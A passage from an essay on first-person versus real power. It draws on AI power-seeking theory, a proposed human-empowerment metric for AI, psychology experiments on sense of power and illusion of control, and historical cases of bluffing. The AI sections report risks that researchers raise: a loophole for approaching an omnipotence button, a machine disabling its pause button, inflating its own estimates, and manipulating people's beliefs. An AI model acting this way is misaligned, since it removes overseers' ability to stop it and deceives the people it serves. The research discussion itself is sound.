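Success would raise her estimate by 0.2 and failure would lower it by 0.8, but she thinks success is four times as likely, so the expected change is zero. If she were certain the plan would work, her estimate would be 1 from the start and escaping wouldn't change it. If a prisoner had no plan and thought she had a 0.05 chance of release, her estimate would rise by 0.95 when a guard unlocked the door.

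A guard who knows nothing about the escape plan might also put the prisoner's chances at 0.05. If she gets out, he will raise his estimate by 0.95 and she will raise hers by 0.2. He will think she has gained a great deal of power, while she will think she has mostly used power she already had.

An agent's estimate of its power, averaged over many goals, can even be certain to fall. An agent that knows everything about the fork has a power of 5/6 before it moves, but 2/3 if it goes left and 3/4 if it goes right, because either path closes off some dead ends. Turner and colleagues therefore count an agent as seeking power when it takes the path that leaves it with more power than the alternative would, even if it ends up with less than it had.

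All this assumes that delay doesn't reduce the value of escaping. If escaping takes ten months and each month multiplies the value by 0.9, a certain escape is worth only about 0.35 today, and the prisoner can expect that figure to rise as the date approaches. This partly answers Miles, since an impatient agent does have less power inside, but it doesn't help with patient agents. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step from one state to another and back with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the POWER of a prisoner behind an unlocked door is within 0.01 of that of someone standing outside.

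The result also gives researchers a way to detect overconfidence. Suppose a hundred prisoners each put their chances of getting out at 0.8, but only 30 of them do. Their average estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.3. When people's estimates of their own power fall on average, the initial estimates were probably too high, and a researcher can see this from the estimates alone.

A commenter on the TurnTrout transcript suggested penalizing an AI system for any action that would make it better at reaching many different goals, based on what the system expects it would do itself, rather than what an ideal agent could do. If the system takes one step toward a button that would make it omnipotent, it can predict that it will take the next step too, so the first step receives a large penalty. But the commenter saw a loophole when the same step also leads toward the system's assigned task. The system may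 then expect the penalty to stop it before it reaches the button, so the first step receives only a small penalty.

### A machine that scores a person's power

If designers want a machine to protect people's power, they have to give it some way of telling how much power people have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, proposes a score for this purpose. The machine doesn't try to work out what a person actually wants. It considers many goals she might have, and estimates how likely she would be to reach each one. Her score in bits is

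$$W=\log_2\sum_{g}V^e(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V^e(g)$ is the machine's estimate of her chance of reaching goal $g$ if she had that goal. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favors reliable success over long shots. Someone who can pick any of $k$ goals and be sure of reaching it has $\log_2 k$ bits.

The machine also keeps a second set of numbers, $V^m(g)$, for the person's own cautious estimate of each chance, and uses them to predict her choices. The two sets can differ because her beliefs about other people may not match the machine's, and because she allows for the least helpful thing the machine might do without breaking a promise. A plan she would practically never choose adds practically nothing to $V^e$, so the twitches would hardly affect the prisoner's score.

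For example, suppose a robot takes a wheelchair user to either the garden or the library, whichever she names. It has promised to take her whenever the elevator is free, which is half the time. When the elevator is busy, the robot plans to use a ramp, which works eight times in ten, but it hasn't promised to. Her cautious estimate is 0.5 for each place. The robot's estimate is $0.5+0.5\times 0.8=0.9$. With $\zeta=2$, her score is

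$$W=\log_2(0.9^2+0.9^2)=\log_2 1.62\approx 0.70$$

Applying the formula to a person's own estimates gives a rough figure for her first-person power, though Heitzig and Potham don't use it this way. Two estimates of 0.5 give $\log_2(0.25+0.25)=-1$ bit. She would get the same score if the robot ignored her and tossed a coin to decide where to take her.

If the robot promised to use the ramp, her own estimate would rise to 0.9. Her score would stay at 0.70, because she would name the place she wants with or without the promise. A machine that maximizes $W$ therefore has a reason to correct someone's pessimism only when the correction would change what that person does.

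In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a machine can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the machine labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a person who always presses the right one scores 1 bit. If it leaves them unlabeled, she can only guess, even though the machine has secretly decided what each one does. Her chance of getting either task is then 0.5, and her score is −1 bit. She would score higher with a machine that always did task A, because one goal would be certain and her score would be 0. Heitzig and Potham say they gave the modeled person this pessimistic view to reward the machine for making such commitments, not for realism. So $V^m$ is a design choice inside the machine's model, and nobody has checked it against what the person really believes.

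Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace the cautious estimate with a general model of how a person behaves given each goal. They also derive the formula from axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal she has no chance of reaching should leave her score unchanged. The present state now always counts as a goal she has attained, so no score can be negative. With no penalty for delay, the wheelchair user has about 1.39 bits by the robot's estimates and 0.58 by her own. The gap shrinks from 1.70 bits to about 0.80, although her beliefs and the robot's are unchanged. The size of such a gap in bits is therefore partly a matter of convention.

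### When the machine is wrong about her

$V^e$ is third-person power, and the machine acts on it. Its mistakes about a person can therefore reduce the power she really has.

Heitzig and Potham analyze how many options a machine should offer someone. More options let her reach more goals, but also make her more likely to pick the wrong one. Suppose she is $r$ times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. The best number to offer is then about $(r-1)/(\zeta-1)$, which is $r-1$ when $\zeta=2$. The table shows what happens if the machine gets $r$ wrong.

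| The machine's mistake | Options it offers | Her score by its estimate | Her real score | Her score with the best menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks $r$ is 20, but it is 7 | 19 | 2.40 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| It thinks $r$ is 7, but it is 20 | 6 | 1.03 | 1.94 | 2.40 |

She loses a little under half a bit from either mistake. But when the machine overrates her, it also overestimates how often she gets what she wants, predicting 53% when the actual rate is 28%.

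A machine can also be wrong about how much it helps. Heitzig and Potham expect that a machine maximizing this kind of score would usually let people pause it. But if it believed it greatly empowered them, it might disable the pause button to avoid leaving them without its help. A machine that overrated its usefulness could disable the button even when people would be better off without it and might want to pause it for that reason.

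More worryingly, a machine could raise a person's score by changing its own estimates instead of her situation. If the robot raised its estimate of the ramp's reliability to 100%, the wheelchair user's score would rise from 0.70 to 1 bit, but she would get stuck on the ramp as often as before. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. Their machine also favors high-scoring actions without always taking the top one, partly because some actions will only seem to empower people.

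The experimental evidence so far doesn't settle how serious this is. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, without knowing where she wanted to go, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. But the training used the robot's model of how she would behave, so the experiment didn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

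Even an accurate machine might have a reason to mislead people, because less accurate beliefs could increase their effective capacity. Suppose two fishing villages would each keep to a quota if they expected the other to, but each correctly expects the other to cheat. If a machine convinced both that the other was honest, both might keep to the quota, and the fish they saved would let everyone reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their machine might manipulate people's expectations of one another in situations like this, and they suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about each other and what the machine predicts.

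### Whose probabilities?

Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries available from different positions, which avoids averaging over goals. Tarsney represents each position as a decision tree, with points where the agent chooses and points where chance determines what happens next. Each branch at a chance point has a "predetermined probability". As with the safe, the result depends on whether that probability is the agent's, an observer's or the true one.

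The difference can be large. In one of Tarsney's examples, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested. Given how the others would respond, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. But suppose each of them thinks the others would overrule her three times in four. By her own probabilities, she can't raise the chance of anchovies above 1/4. She may decide that suggesting them isn't worth the embarrassment, and so never learn that the others would have agreed.

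Tarsney's theorems predict which positions an agent will choose, assuming it maximizes expected utility. An agent can only do that using the probabilities it has, so the predictions have to use those too. The true probabilities are the right ones for predicting what will happen after it has chosen.

Neither choice helps with plans that the agent can't find. If Boris has a winning strategy in chess, it is in his tree, and it wins with probability 1 because chess has no chance points. A description of his effective capacity would have to leave out the strategies he would never find, which brings back Pace's question about where to draw the line.

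### Who tries and who succeeds

In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million but will live on the run. She thinks her chance of success is about 50%.

Suppose that, compared with keeping her job, success is worth 10 to her and failure is worth −6. She puts her chance of success at 0.5, which makes the attempt worth $0.5\times 10-0.5\times 6=2$, so she goes ahead. If her real chance is only 0.05, the attempt is worth −5.2. She would go ahead at any estimate above 0.375, whatever her real chance was. A more skilled colleague with the same preferences might have a real chance of 0.95 but think it was 0.2, and so not try. Another colleague might never think of hacking the system. Carlsmith notes that an AI system's search can similarly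 miss plans that it would have liked.

An agent's first-person power affects what it chooses to attempt, while its effective capacity affects the result. If the company wants to know who will try to rob it, it should find out what its employees think they could get away with. To know how much money it could lose, it has to find out what they could actually do. It should also worry about the skilled colleague's best-case capacity if someone might tell him how weak the payment system is.

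## How accurately do people judge their own power and that of others?

Psychologists usually don't know a person's real chance of succeeding at something, so most compare what the person believes about her own power with what other people believe about it. The two tend to agree moderately well, but they could agree and both be wrong. Better evidence of error comes from laboratory tasks in which the experimenter sets how much control people have.

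### Asking people how much power they have

Psychologists use *sense of power* to mean a person's perception of their own capacity to influence others, which is first-person power restricted to power over people. Cameron Anderson, Oliver John and Dacher Keltner published the standard questionnaire in *The Personal Sense of Power* (2012), after testing it on nine samples totalling 1,141 people. Respondents rate its eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements include positive ones, such as being able to get others to listen, and negative ones, such as "My ideas and opinions are often ignored". Researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements before averaging.

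The statements can refer to relationships in general or to a particular one. Anderson, John and Keltner found that people's sense of power with a friend was only moderately related to their sense of power with a parent, so a single overall score does not show a good deal of the variation between relationships.

Körner, Heydasch and Schütz (2022), in *It's All About Power*, translated the questionnaire into German and gave it to 573 people, most of them women. They dropped two statements that fitted badly with the rest. People's scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of .74 between the first answers and those six weeks later. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means no such relationship.)

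The average score was 5.04, well above the middle of the scale, but this doesn't show that people overrate their own power, because no score corresponds to a correct answer. The average was 5.55 for being able to get people to listen and only 3.57 for having a great deal of power, and someone could agree with the first statement and disagree with the second without contradiction.

The scores were only weakly related to formal position. They correlated .20 with managerial responsibility, .18 with socioeconomic status and −.03 with the number of employees a person supervised. One participant with 600 employees distorted the last figure, but it was still only .08 without this person, and .16 when Körner and colleagues left out everyone with more than ten employees. The scores correlated more strongly with dominance (.60), self-esteem (.52) and neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and low mood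 (−.54).

The sense of power may be more than a matter of mood, despite its correlations with dominance, self-esteem and neuroticism. Those traits were also self-rated, so anyone who generally describes herself in glowing terms would strengthen the correlations. Forceful people may also really get their way more often. The link with position may be weak because the questionnaire asked about relationships in general, and a manager with a staff of 50 may have no influence over her friends. The weak link shows that a job title is a poor substitute for asking people how powerful they feel, but it doesn't show that their answers are wrong.

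### Knowing one's place

Many psychologists have argued that most people hold inflated views of themselves. *Knowing Your Place* (Anderson, Srivastava and colleagues, 2006) argues that people's views of their own status in a group are an exception. It defines status as the prominence, respect and influence a person has in the eyes of others. Its two studies of face-to-face groups compared how members saw their own status with how the rest of the group saw it.

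Subtracting the rating others give a person from the rating she gives herself can mislead, because some people rate everyone highly. Suppose the average status rating in a group is 4 out of 7. Ana gives the other members an average of 6, they give her an average of 3, and she gives herself 6. She seems to overrate herself by 3 points. But she rates the others 2 points above the group average, and they rate her 1 point below it. If she judged herself as generously as she judges others and took the group's view of her into account, she would give herself $4+2-1=5$. She therefore overrates herself in particular by only 1 point. Anderson, Srivastava and colleagues used a method called the social relations model, which separates these influences.

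One study found that people's views of their own status in a group closely matched the group's view. People did not generally overrate their status, and groups were less accepting of those who did. The researchers' explanation is that a group doesn't much mind if someone privately thinks she is a better driver than she is, but if she thinks she is in charge when nobody else does, she will interrupt and give orders, and the others will resent it. People therefore have a reason to judge their status correctly and plenty of feedback to help them.

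In 2008, Anderson, Daniel Ames and Samuel Gosling followed up with another study of laboratory groups and found that people who overrated their status earned less for their work. Other members also liked them less and saw them as disruptive. The direction of cause and effect is hard to establish, though, because a group that dislikes someone for another reason may give him low status ratings, which would make his own unchanged rating look inflated. A fair test has to compare people who receive the same status ratings from their groups but rate themselves differently.

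Status is unusually easy to judge because it consists of other people's opinions. If everyone in a group looks up to Ana, she has high status, and the group can't be collectively mistaken about that as it can about power. Suppose a club's treasurer has to sign every payment, but most members don't know this and think of her as a clerk. She has low status and a great deal of power, and if she rates her power far above where the members would, she is right. So the finding that people know their status is good evidence that they can read other people's opinions of them, but weaker evidence that they know what they can do.

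### What strangers can tell from 50 words

Group members can watch each other, but the judges in *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024) were strangers who had to judge a writer's sense of power from a short text. In the first study, 200 people from the general public described themselves in up to five sentences (49 words on average) and rated their own sense of power on a questionnaire. 105 judges, mostly students, each read ten descriptions and filled in the same questionnaire as they thought it applied to each writer. In the second study, 200 working people described themselves in their jobs, and 202 judges each read five descriptions.

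About five judges rated each writer. Their average rating correlated with the writer's own at .50 in the first study and .37 in the second. Single judges' ratings correlated less strongly, at .36 and .24, because averaging removes some of the judges' individual quirks. The judges largely agreed with each other.

These results are impressive for so little text, but they leave a lot of room for disagreement. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .50 means that the strangers would rank two randomly chosen writers in the same order as the writers' own ratings about two times in three, compared with one time in two by guessing.

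A correlation also doesn't reflect the overall level of the ratings. It would be just as high if every stranger added two points to every score. In the second study, Körner and colleagues also asked about power at work, and the levels of those ratings were far apart.

| What people rated (1 to 7) | Writers' own average | Strangers' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of power, general self-descriptions | 4.98 | 4.51 | .50 |
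| Sense of power, descriptions of a job | 5.18 | 4.66 | .37 |
| Power at work | 2.76 | 4.01 | .33 |

The writers rated their general sense of power about half a point higher than the strangers did, but rated their power at work 1.25 points lower. Perhaps employees feel constraints that an outsider can't see. Or perhaps the strangers had little information and stayed near the scale's midpoint of 4. They seem to have had trouble telling the two kinds of power apart, since their ratings of the two correlated at .80, compared with .52 for the writers' own ratings.

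Körner and colleagues examined how people's word use correlated with their ratings of their own power and with strangers' ratings of it. Tentative words such as "maybe" went with low ratings from both. In the job descriptions, the correlation was −.28 for the writers' ratings and −.24 for the strangers'. Other cues were related to only one set of ratings. Strangers gave lower ratings for power at work to people who mentioned women more often (−.15), but mentions of women were almost unrelated to the writers' own ratings (−.05). The strangers may have been relying on a stereotype.

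### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Körner and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the match between strangers' ratings and self-ratings. This suits their purpose, since they wanted to know whether strangers can tell how powerful a writer *feels*, and the writer is the best authority on that. But if the question is how much influence the writer actually has, both ratings are estimates and could be wrong.

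Suppose that cheerful people feel powerful and that strangers take cheerful people to be powerful, but that cheerfulness has nothing to do with real influence. If each rating has a correlation of .7 with cheerfulness and the ratings have nothing else in common, the correlation between them will be

$$0.7\times 0.7=0.49$$

This is almost exactly what Körner and colleagues found in their first study, although neither rating in the example reflects influence at all. If the ratings reflected real influence instead of cheerfulness, both would be quite accurate but the correlation between them would be the same, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the ratings are accurate.

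Körner and colleagues checked one shared cue, positive tone, by asking 30 more judges how positively each writer came across and adjusting for their answers. The correlation for sense of power fell from .50 to .37 in the first study and from .37 to .26 in the second. Positive tone therefore explains part of the agreement. The rest could reflect real influence or other shared cues, such as how confidently someone writes.

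Self-descriptions are especially likely to pass on the writer's errors, because a stranger reading one has only the writer's word. The retired clerk would wrongly say that she can't open the safe, and a stranger would have no reason to doubt her.

Recording who gets their way doesn't reliably measure power, because people can get what they want without having caused it. In *Seeing power in action*, Magee (2009) gave 62 groups of six master's students 15 minutes to choose a color to represent the group. Each member had secret instructions to push for red, blue or yellow, or to block one of them. Afterwards, members rated people whose instructions matched the outcome about 0.7 points more powerful on a seven-point scale.

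Some of those people probably did sway the decision. But blue was already the favorite in 35 of the groups, so a member who pushed for blue could look influential when the group was doing what it wanted anyway. Half the groups chose another color, such as green or purple, so everyone told to block a color succeeded, whether or not they had said anything useful. Magee therefore adjusted for the outcome. The group members seem to have treated a good result as a sign of power, like the people in Jenkins and Ward's experiments, who judged control by the number of successes.

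### The woman who moved the fan

Magee was mainly interested in another cue, readiness to act. He argued that people think of the powerful as free to do what they want, and so see action as a sign of power. In the color experiment, the member whose role was to propose goals and procedures was rated about half a point more powerful than the three members whose roles were to listen, invite contributions or reconcile disagreements. The other five experiments gave observers a short text or video. The table shows the average ratings of power, again out of 7.

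| What the observers read or saw | Readier to act | Less ready to act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planning a move abroad, or still weighing it up | 4.34 | 3.55 |
| A president's speech about acting, or about deliberating | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| A drug regulator voting to approve a new drug, or to reject it | 3.93 | 3.21 |
| A woman turning away an annoying fan, or putting up with it | 4.51 | 3.05 |
| The same two videos, shown to a new group | 4.30 | 2.60 |

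In the drug example, the regulator belongs to a committee that votes in private. A vote to reject counts as much as a vote to approve, but observers thought the person who voted for change had more control over resources and people at the agency.

Magee told observers that the woman in the 19-second fan videos was either a supervisor or a subordinate at a nearby organization, though she was an actor. In the last experiment, eight of the 14 people who saw her move the fan took her for a supervisor, compared with none of the 14 who saw her put up with it. Other observers heard that she had tossed a coin to decide whether to move any unusual objects in the room. Among them, three of 13 took her for a supervisor when she moved the fan, and three of 13 when she didn't.

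The observers gave her much less credit for an action that the coin had decided, so they were not entirely naive. But even with the coin, those who saw her move the fan thought that she generally acted more of her own free will.

The same woman appears in both videos, so her real power can't explain the difference in ratings. Her readiness to act was still a reasonable clue for observers to use if powerful people do act more readily. Magee doesn't address how accurate such judgments are, but he cites an earlier experiment in which people who had just recalled having power were more likely to move an annoying fan.

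How strongly moving the fan suggests that someone has power depends on how common powerful people are. Suppose that 70% of supervisors and 40% of subordinates would move the fan. If half of the people in such videos are supervisors, then 64% of those who move the fan are supervisors. If only one person in ten is a supervisor, the figure is 16%. Observers who ignored how common supervisors are would mistake far too many subordinates for supervisors.

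Inaction might also make someone look powerful in some settings. Magee suggests that when everyone else in a group is rushing about, the one person who sits still may look the most powerful, because she seems to be the only one doing as she pleases.

### Keeping a resolution

*Self-Control Signals and Affords Power* (Wu, Smallman and Smith, 2024) found across seven studies that visible self-control makes people look more powerful. The opposite might be expected if doing as one pleases looks powerful, because people who give in to temptation are doing as they please. This idea has some support, since observers rate people who arrive late and put their feet on the table as more powerful.

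In the first study, 201 people read short profiles of two supposed candidates for leader of their group. One candidate was keeping a New Year's resolution pretty well and the other was not. On average, participants rated the successful candidate's power at 4.94 out of 7, compared with 4.53 for the other, and gave the successful candidate 5.6 of their 10 votes. The researchers varied which profile contained which answer about the resolution, so nothing else about the candidates could explain the gap.

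In the next study, Wu and colleagues asked 224 workers to name a colleague and then describe an occasion when that colleague had shown either high or low self-control. Workers who described high self-control rated the colleague's power at 5.38 on average, compared with 4.38 among those who described low self-control. The researchers assigned the kind of occasion at random after the workers had named a colleague, so the two groups of colleagues should have been about equally powerful. The one-point difference in third-person power therefore came from the kind of incident the workers recalled.

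In most of the studies, the person with more self-control had also behaved differently. In the last study, Wu and colleagues kept the person's performance the same and changed only the goal. Someone who set a modest goal and exceeded it looked more powerful than someone who set an ambitious goal and missed it. By the same reasoning, a manager who promises 5% growth and delivers 8% will look more powerful than one who promises 12% and delivers 8%.

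A manager who meets her targets may know better what she can do, or be more disciplined, than one who misses them. But she can also improve her record by setting lower targets, and an observer who sees only whether people meet their targets can't tell which of these explains her success.

### Lottery tickets and dice

None of these studies has a true figure to compare the ratings with. Games of chance provide one, because nobody can influence a fair lottery. Ellen Langer introduced the term *illusion of control* in 1975 for an expectation of success that is higher than the odds justify. In one of her experiments, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket, while others took the one the seller handed them. When an experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

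In another experiment, people bet on drawing a higher card than an opponent. They bet about 16 cents a round against a badly dressed man who seemed nervous, and about 11 cents against one who seemed confident. Langer argued that features that would matter in a game of skill, such as an opponent's manner, lead people to treat chance as if it were skill.

The lottery result doesn't directly show that people thought a ticket they picked was more likely to win. They might have asked a high price because they were attached to the ticket, or worried about how they would feel if they sold it and it won. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), by Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons, reports 17 experiments on the effect with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to win. When it did, the reason was that some participants already thought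 certain options were better and picked those.

Someone who thinks 7 is a lucky number, for example, will be more hopeful if she can pick it. She is wrong about the number, but choosing didn't give her the belief. Langer's conclusion that choice itself creates an illusion of control therefore looks doubtful, although people can still have false beliefs about games of chance.

Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2009), in *Illusory Control*, tested whether power makes such illusions worse. In their first experiment, 38 participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or a neutral subject. Each could then win $5 by predicting the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it or let the experimenter do it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with 58% of those who had recalled lacking it and 69% of those who had written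 about a neutral subject. In two further experiments, people who had recalled having power, or who had taken the role of a manager, also believed they had more control over outcomes beyond their reach.

The die experiment is weak evidence by itself. With about a dozen people in each group, the difference between the powerful and neutral groups was about four people. Rolling the die also cost nothing, so people may have chosen it because it was more fun. Researchers could run a fairer test by asking people to estimate their chances of winning, or by charging them a few cents to roll.

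The writing exercise may also be a fairly weak way to make people feel powerful. When Körner and colleagues tried it on 175 people, the average sense of power was 5.04 after recalling having power and 4.67 after recalling lacking it, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. A change that small could still affect how people behave, but it would be surprising if it reliably took a group from 69% to 100%. The experiment also doesn't show that people with real, lasting power overrate their control, since they get feedback that someone in a ten-minute exercise does not.

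### Are depressed people more realistic?

If feeling powerful creates illusions of control, feeling powerless might protect against them. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had proposed something like this in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), with the subtitle "Sadder but wiser?" On each of 40 trials, a student either pressed a button or did not, and a green light then either came on or stayed off. At the end, the student rated how much control she had over the light, from 0 to 100. The standard measure of her real control is

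$$\Delta P=P(\text{light}\mid\text{press})-P(\text{light}\mid\text{no press})$$

If a light comes on 75% of the time when a person presses a button and 25% of the time when she doesn't, she has 50 percentage points of control over it. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, she has none.

When the students had some control over the light, both the depressed and the non-depressed judged it fairly well. When they had none, students who weren't depressed thought they had a good deal of control if the light came on often or if it won them money. Depressed students were less inclined to think so. This finding became known as *depressive realism*, and it drew much attention because many therapists assumed that depression distorts people's judgment.

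A task in which people have no control is a poor test of realism on its own, because anyone who habitually gives low ratings will do well on it. Suppose a pessimist always rates their control at 10, while an optimist rates hers at 30, 45, 60 and 75 when it is really 0, 25, 50 and 75. At zero control, the pessimist is off by 10 points and the optimist by 30. Across all four tasks, the pessimist is off by 32.5 points on average and the optimist by 15. Only the optimist gives higher ratings to the tasks she can influence. Alloy and Abramson's depressed students, unlike this pessimist, did notice when they had control, but many later discussions of depressive realism cite only the tasks in which they had none.

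Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore pointed out that most experiments on illusions of control give people little or no control, so any mistake will tend to be an overestimate. In experiments they published in 2011, people who had a lot of control tended to underestimate it. Participants' estimates fell too close to the middle, rather than being consistently too high.

Later work has cast doubt on depressive realism. Rachel Msetfi and colleagues (2005) found that depressed and non-depressed people differed in their judgments only when the pauses between trials were long. This suggests that the groups differ in how they take account of the time when nothing happens. It is hard to see why realism about one's own power would depend on a pause of several seconds.

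Michael Moore and David Fresco (2012) combined 75 studies, with 7,305 participants, of judgments about control and many other things. The overall effect was very small, at 0.07 of a standard deviation. Both groups were too optimistic, the depressed participants by 0.14 of a standard deviation and the others by 0.29.

Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) then repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students, after registering their plans. They asked for estimates of control both during the task and at the end, and added a separate test of overconfidence. Symptoms of depression were unrelated to illusory control or overconfidence. This result and the tiny effect in the combined studies make it unlikely that depressed people are noticeably better judges of their own control.

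Depressed people may still *feel* much less powerful. When the German team gave its questionnaire to 183 members of online communities for people with mental disorders, the average sense of power was 3.91, compared with 5.04 in the main sample. Most of those who had a diagnosis reported major depression. The illness can make people underrate themselves, which could explain the low scores. But people with mental disorders also face stigma, so others may in fact ignore their opinions more often. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only whether people believe others ignore them.

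## When does believing in someone's power make it real?

If colleagues ignore a woman because they think she has no influence, she will have little influence over them. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that "Reputation of power, is Power", because people who need protection follow whoever seems able to provide it. He also counted servants and friends as power, since they add their strength to their leader's.

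Suppose villagers hear a false rumor that a landowner has 20 armed men, and 15 villagers offer to fight for him in return for his protection. He now has 15 armed men, and news of them may attract more. Hobbes wrote that power, like fame, grows as it goes along.

A reputation can attract enemies as well as friends. Hobbes thought that wealth gives a man power if he is generous with it, but that a rich man who keeps his money to himself only makes others envious and becomes their prey.

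### A hundred officers

Suppose a ruler has 100 officers, and each obeys an order only if he expects at least 60 of the others to obey. An officer who refuses along with most of the others goes unpunished, but one who refuses almost alone goes to prison. All 100 obey if they expect each other to obey, and none do if they expect each other to refuse. The ruler, the officers and the prison are the same in both cases, so the officers' expectations determine whether the ruler has power. By contrast, a person with the right code can open a safe whatever anyone believes.

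The officers don't have to admire the ruler. Each could privately think him a fool and still obey, because he expects the others to.

| Share of the others each officer expects to obey | Officers who obey | The expectation was |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Right |
| Half | 0 | Too high |
| Four fifths | 100 | Too low |
| All | 100 | Right |

Suppose the officers disagree at first, and each expects the others to do tomorrow what they did today. If 61 obey on Monday, every officer has seen at least 60 others obey, so all 100 obey on Tuesday. If only 55 obey on Monday, nobody has seen enough others obey, so they all refuse on Tuesday. So a rumor that changed six officers' minds on Sunday night could decide whether the ruler had complete power or none.

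Belief can give a ruler only limited power, though. If 45 officers have resolved never to obey him, the other 55 might obey once, expecting everyone to join in, but each would see only 54 others doing so and would stop. Anyone who thinks this ruler can command his officers for long is wrong. At the other extreme, if 60 officers are so loyal that they would obey whatever the rest did, the remaining 40 will soon obey too. Expectations determine the outcome only between these extremes.

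### Campfires and missiles

A bluff gets results from a false belief. Suppose a commander with 200 men lights a thousand campfires around a town, and the general inside concludes that he faces an army and surrenders. The commander could never have stormed the town, so the general overestimated the commander's power to do that. But this mistake gave the commander the power to get the town by demanding it.

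Deterrence also depends on belief, whether or not anyone is bluffing, because a potential attacker can act only on his own estimate of the odds. Suppose he values taking a town at 10 and a failed assault at −20. He will attack only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 2/3. If he puts it at 0.5, the assault looks worth $0.5\times 10-0.5\times 20=-5$, so he stays home, even if his real chance is 0.9. The weak defenders are safe until something changes his mind. Since he never attacks, he never learns the real odds, and the defenders' reputation can last for years.

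Strength doesn't deter an attacker who doesn't believe in it. If his real chance of winning is 0.1 but he thinks it is 0.8, the assault looks worth 4 to him and he goes ahead. The defenders will probably win, but they could have avoided the battle if he had known how strong they were.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev relied on a bluff of this kind in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to fire, but after it launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, he boasted that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans came to believe that the United States had fallen behind. In 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet bases, American officials announced that the United States was well ahead. By then, fear of a "missile gap" had helped persuade the United States to build more missiles, so the boast probably left the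 Soviet Union further behind.

### How rival governments judged each other

Realists explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Policy World Meets Academia*, they presume that states generally perceive this distribution accurately. The political scientist William Wohlforth doubted this, and in *The Elusive Balance* (1993) he traced how Soviet and American leaders saw the balance of power between 1945 and 1989.

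In 1945 the Soviet Union had an enormous army in Europe, while the United States had the atomic bomb and a far larger economy. Without a war between them, nobody could establish how much each of these advantages was worth, and each government could find evidence for the view that suited it. Wohlforth argues from this history that power affects international politics largely through decision-makers' beliefs about it, which can shift quickly while armies and economies change slowly. On this view, the two governments clashed partly because they disagreed about how strong each was and what standing that strength entitled them to. A reviewer in *Slavic Review* thought Wohlforth had cast doubt on histories that blame the Cold War on one side or the other.

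American fears of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s gave Khrushchev some bargaining power. This is good evidence that perceived power affects what governments do, though leaders often exaggerate, which makes it hard to know what they really believed. It's weaker evidence that perceived power becomes real, because the fears didn't give Khrushchev any more missiles.

*The Perception of Power* (1987), Wohlforth's study of how Russia looked to others before the First World War, helps show that a reputation for power can even be dangerous. It includes an account of a conversation with Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, which the history blog Roads to the Great War reprints in *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2021). Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he didn't know how Germany could cope after that. He wanted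 Germany to bring about a war soon, while the two sides were still more or less evenly matched.

Russia's growing strength made it a valuable ally for France, as Hobbes would have predicted, but it also gave Moltke a reason to fight before Russia grew any stronger. Germany's later defeat of Russia, while it was also fighting France and Britain, doesn't prove Moltke wrong, because he feared the army Russia would have had by 1917 if left in peace.

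### Trying harder and being able to do more

An agent's belief about its own power can also affect what it achieves. In 1977 the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term *self-efficacy* for a person's belief that she can do what a situation requires. He distinguished it from her belief about what doing it would achieve. Someone may be sure that daily exercise would improve her health but doubt that she could keep it up. Bandura argued that self-efficacy affects what people attempt, how hard they try and how long they persist. He also argued that its strongest source is past success.

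Such a belief can change a person's effort, her ability, or both:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{she tries})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{she tries})$$

The retired clerk would succeed nine times in ten if she tried to open the safe. If her doubts are so strong that she tries only one time in ten, the safe opens 9% of the time. If a friend persuades her to try every time, it opens 90% of the time, although her ability hasn't changed. But if her doubts also made her hands shake, so that she typed the code correctly only six times in ten, they would reduce her ability too. A researcher could separate the effect on trying from the effect on ability by paying everyone to try and checking whether the confident people still did better. Over months or years the two effects are harder to separate, because people who expect to improve tend to practice more, which can increase their ability.

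People with high self-efficacy generally perform better, but this may be partly because success makes people confident. Raising self-efficacy in experiments doesn't always improve performance. Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues (2002) raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students playing a logic game, and those students did worse in the next round. In a second study, players with higher self-efficacy became overconfident and made more errors. Confidence probably helps most when people would otherwise give up, and may hurt when they need to check their work.

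### The dogs that stopped jumping

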